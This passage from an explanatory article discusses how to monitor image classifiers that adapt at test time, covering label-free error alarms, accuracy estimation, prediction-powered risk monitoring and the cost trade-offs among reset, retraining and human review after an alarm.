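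An alarm does not show that adaptation caused the problem, and an operator could also be wrong to assume that adaptation is helping when there is no alarm. In the ageing camera example, the tolerance is an error rate of 20%. If half the images are noisy, the adapted model's error rate of 24.95% justifies an alarm, but switching back to the unadapted model would raise it to 41.90%. If none are noisy, adaptation does slight harm, but the monitor correctly raises no alarm because the error rate is still within the tolerance.

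Schirmer and colleagues saw the first pattern on ImageNet-C when they gradually increased the noise. The risk still became unacceptable with Tent, but later than with the unadapted model.

An operator with labels could run a second confidence sequence on the difference between the adapted and unadapted models' losses. This would require two predictions per input and would show whether adaptation had helped so far. Unlike a one-off certificate, it would apply even as the model changes. It would not show whether a different update would have worked better.

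### Using uncertainty in place of labels

Standard TTA has no target labels, so Schirmer and colleagues replace the loss with a *loss proxy*, a quantity that the system can compute from the input and the model. Their main proxy is the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest class probability. The system flags an input as a probable error if its uncertainty is above a threshold λ_k. For 0-1 loss, the error rate on a batch is

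Pr(flagged) − Pr(flagged and correct) + Pr(not flagged and wrong).

Only the first term is observable without labels. To deal with the other two, the method assumes that, on average over the stream so far,

Pr(flagged and correct) ≤ Pr₀(flagged and correct) + Pr(not flagged and wrong),

where Pr₀ refers to the unadapted model on the source distribution. In words, correct predictions that the system flags in deployment must not outnumber those it flags on the source by more than the errors it misses. Substituting this into the error rate gives

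R̄_t ≥ average share flagged − Pr₀(flagged and correct).

The operator can estimate the last term from labelled source data. The monitor computes a confidence sequence for this bound and compares it with U + ε as before. For losses between 0 and 1, such as squared error in the probabilities, "wrong" means a loss above some level τ, and the monitor multiplies the bound by τ.

The following figures show how the bound can work or fail:

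| | Source | Useful uncertainty | Too little confidence | Too much confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 6% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| Flagged and correct | 4% | 8% | 20% | 3% |
| Not flagged and wrong | 4% | 6% | 2% | 38% |
| Actual error rate | 10% | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| Label-free lower bound | | 26% | 26% | 1% |

In the second column, the assumption holds because 8% is less than 4% + 6%, and the bound is close to the true error rate. In the third, the model has become less confident but not much less accurate, so the assumption fails and the monitor could raise a false alarm. In the last column, the assumption holds easily, since 3% is less than 4% + 38%, but the bound is almost useless. So the assumption protects the operator against false alarms, but the monitor can still fail to raise an alarm when it should.

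A fixed threshold would not work for long, because Tent steadily lowers the model's uncertainty and the system would flag fewer and fewer inputs. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new model on the labelled source examples and choose the threshold that best separates its errors from its correct predictions. They measure this by the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP),

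where TP counts the errors flagged, FN the errors missed and FP the correct predictions flagged.

This recalibration takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 source examples and batches of 32, the system makes about 31 extra predictions for every input it serves. Using only 100 source examples made little difference in the experiments, apart from a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

### Alarms on four streams

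Schirmer and colleagues tested the label-free monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, which uses pseudo-labels and an objective similar to mutual information. They allowed the error rate to rise by 5 percentage points and set the total false-alarm probability at 20%, which is quite high.

| Stream | What happened to the error rate | Label-free alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | Stayed within the tolerance | Silent |
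| ImageNet-C, severe Gaussian noise | Exceeded it immediately | Sounded in under 25 batches of 32 images |
| Yearbook, portraits from later decades | Exceeded it | Sounded promptly |
| FMoW-Time, satellite images from later years | Rose but stayed within the tolerance | Silent |

The results were the same for all four methods. Two alternatives did worse. The first, which treated average uncertainty as the error rate, raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary ImageNet images and missed the problem on Yearbook with every method. The second, a 2024 bound by Amoukou and colleagues designed for models that do not adapt, raised the same false alarm and missed the severe noise in three of five cases.

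Four streams are a small test, and Schirmer and colleagues report that their assumption sometimes failed. In some streams the violation was slight and came early, when the wide confidence allowance may prevent false alarms. For the unadapted model under severe noise, the violation lasted for the whole stream, because the threshold never changes if the model does not.

The monitor also missed severe shifts with T3A and STAD, which adapt only the network's last layer. These methods rescale that layer's weights, which makes the model's uncertainty similar for all inputs, so uncertainty no longer separates errors from correct predictions. The bound was tighter when the proxy was the distance from an input's features to the nearest class prototype instead of uncertainty. The operator therefore has to match the proxy to the adaptation method, and needs a labelled target stream to check the match.

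### A model that collapses into confident errors

Even a monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty can detect that the model has collapsed. Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images, setting ε at 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

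The recalibrated threshold probably explains this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that always predicts the same one is also wrong on about 99.9% of the labelled source images. The threshold with the highest F1 score then flags nearly all of them, however confident the model is. It also flags nearly all the target images, so the bound rises towards 100%.

This can fail if the collapse is so extreme that every confidence rounds to 100%. Uncertainty is then zero for every input, so no positive threshold flags anything. A simple safeguard is to monitor the adapted model's accuracy on the source examples, which the system already computes during recalibration.

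Neither check helps if the model is still accurate on the source but confidently wrong on the target. For example, after a conditional shift, the model may treat the wet road just as it treated the dry one, while its confidence on source images remains justified. The system then flags few target inputs, as in the last column of the earlier table, and source accuracy looks normal.

### Estimating accuracy and testing for drift

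*AETTA* (2024) presents a way to estimate an adapting model's accuracy directly. According to Schirmer and colleagues, it measures disagreement between the model's predictions under dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If these small changes often alter the prediction, the model is probably wrong often.

Suppose a network with dropout predicts "lorry" 80% of the time and "car" 20% of the time for a group of similar images. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of the images are lorries, the error rate of a single run is also 32%. If a shift reduces the share of lorries to half, the error rate rises to 50% but the disagreement stays at 32%. Estimating error from disagreement therefore depends on calibration, which the label-free alarm does not require. Disagreement alone would also miss a full collapse, because runs of a model that always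 predicts one class never disagree.

An accuracy estimate is useful for comparing models or deciding when to reset, but it carries no limit on false alarms.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) use a sequential test for changes in the entropy of the model's predictions. It works like a series of bets that the entropy has changed. If nothing has changed, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose the gambler bets 20% of their current money on each input having entropy above the source median. If 70% of target inputs do, the money typically reaches $20 after about 50 inputs.

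An operator can use such a test to leave the model alone until the inputs have clearly changed, which avoids needless updates on source-like data. However, detecting a change is not enough to justify adapting. The change in entropy may be harmless, and if the shift is harmful, the update may make it worse.

### Monitoring with a few labels

An operator who can label a small share of the target inputs can avoid the untestable assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. Their estimate of the risk at each step is

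η × (synthetic risk on the unlabelled inputs) + (true risk on the labelled inputs) − η × (synthetic risk on the labelled inputs),

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic labels suggest an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs they suggest 18%, but the true rate is 26%. The synthetic labels therefore miss 8 points of error, and the corrected estimate is 28%.

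If the labelled inputs are a random sample of the stream, the estimate is correct on average, and poor synthetic labels only make it noisier. The method then uses the same kind of confidence sequence as before, so it needs no assumption about uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a frozen image classifier under gradually increasing noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The risk became unacceptable at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled inputs. The label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm. This failure was found independently, but on a frozen model, where Schirmer and colleagues had already found that their monitor's assumption can fail.

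In a second test, a language model began at step 200 to receive questions it could not answer, and its running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. It came at step 450 when a stronger model, GPT-4.1, produced the labels and the system adjusted η from past data. Synthetic labels therefore reduced the delay only slightly, and most of it was due to the running average and the shortage of labels.

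Synthetic labels can even slow the alarm if the system relies on them too much. They make individual estimates range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, which widens the confidence bound. Suppose the true error rate is 30%, the alarm threshold is 20%, and the true and synthetic errors have a correlation of 0.8. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and α_test = 20%, Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula gives a delay of 88 steps with labels alone. Adding synthetic labels cuts the delay to 71 steps for η = 0.5, but the heavier reliance at η = 1 raises it to 89.

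Zhang and colleagues did not test adapting models and leave the combination with TTA to future work.

### Choosing a response

Schirmer and colleagues stop adaptation when the alarm sounds. They leave open whether the operator should then reset the model or take it offline, and the right choice depends on what caused the alarm.

A *reset* helps if adaptation has damaged the model, as in a collapse. Running the unadapted model on the recent inputs can reveal such damage. If the adapted model predicts one class for everything and the unadapted one does not, the case for a reset is strong. If both give varied predictions, the operator needs labels, ideally for inputs on which they disagree, to tell which model is better.

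After a reset, the operator also has to restart the monitor, or the old errors will keep the running risk high. Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If each run limits that chance to 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten runs could be as high as 50%, unless the operator divides the 5% among the runs.

*Abstaining*, with a person handling the difficult cases, works well when the errors are concentrated in a recognisable group, such as noisy images, but a collapsed model's confidence scores cannot be used to find its errors. *Recalibrating* corrects the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases by risk. It can fix a lender's estimate of how many borrowers will default, but not a failure to tell good borrowers from bad ones. *Retraining* on new labels can fix both. *Withdrawing* the model makes sense when no available model is within the tolerance,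 or while retraining is under way.

The ageing camera can illustrate the costs. Suppose it takes 1,000 images a day, half of them noisy, and a person can classify an image correctly for $1. Retraining takes five days, costs $3,000 including labels, and produces a model with a 10% error rate. The total costs over 30 days depend on the cost of an error:

| Response | $2 per error | $5 per error |
|---|---|---|
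| Reset to the unadapted model | $25,140 | $62,850 |
| Keep adapting | $14,970 | $37,425 |
| People classify noisy images, unadapted model does the rest | $17,640 | $21,600 |
| Withdraw the model, people classify everything | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Retrain, keep adapting in the meantime | $10,495 | $21,738 |
| Retrain, people classify noisy images in the meantime | $10,940 | $19,100 |

Resetting is the most expensive option when each error costs $5, and the second most expensive, after withdrawal, when each error costs $2. Retraining is the cheapest option at both prices, but the best stopgap is adaptation at $2 per error and using people at $5.

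Retraining also has to pay for itself before conditions change again. At $2 per error, the retrained model saves $299 a day compared with adaptation, so it recovers the $3,000 about ten days after it goes into service. If a technician will replace the sensor within two weeks, adapting until then is cheaper. With a tolerance of 20%, however, neither the adapted nor the unadapted model is acceptable on its own, whatever the costs.

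### When retraining is worth the cost

An operator may also be unsure whether an alarm is genuine. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

Pr(shift) > (cost of retraining needlessly) / (cost of not retraining after a shift).

In his illustration, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day. If the model would otherwise stay in use for ten days, the loss is $5,000, so retraining is worthwhile when the probability of a shift is above 20%. If retraining would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 40%.

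The false-alarm limit is not the probability that an alarm is false. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 5% of deployments, and the monitor detects 90% of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 20% of the other deployments, the probability of a harmful shift after an alarm is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 19%,

just below Katz's threshold in the example. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 49%, and retraining is clearly worthwhile. A stricter limit delays the alarm, so the operator has to weigh the cost of waiting against the cost of acting on weak evidence.

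In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared update policies on loans issued from 2010 to 2018. They trained a tree model on earlier loans to predict defaults, and penalized each retraining by 5 units and each recalibration by 1. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

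| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Cost of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations, triggered by drift and poor performance | 0.641 | 0.032 | 7 |

Rahman and Tabassum give the cost of the last policy as 12, although their prices for the listed actions add up to 7. The difference equals the price of one retraining, so they may have counted the initial training, which they did not charge to the policy of never updating. They also chose this policy's thresholds using its results on the same nine years, so it would probably do worse on new data.

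The selective policy achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining for much less money. Whether the savings justify the smaller gain depends on the number of loans. At Katz's price of $1,000 per retraining, yearly retraining would cost about $840 a year more than the selective policy. The dataset averages over 100,000 loans a year, so the difference is less than one cent per loan. Even at $100,000 per retraining, it would be less than a dollar per loan, which a lender could recover by avoiding a few more defaults.
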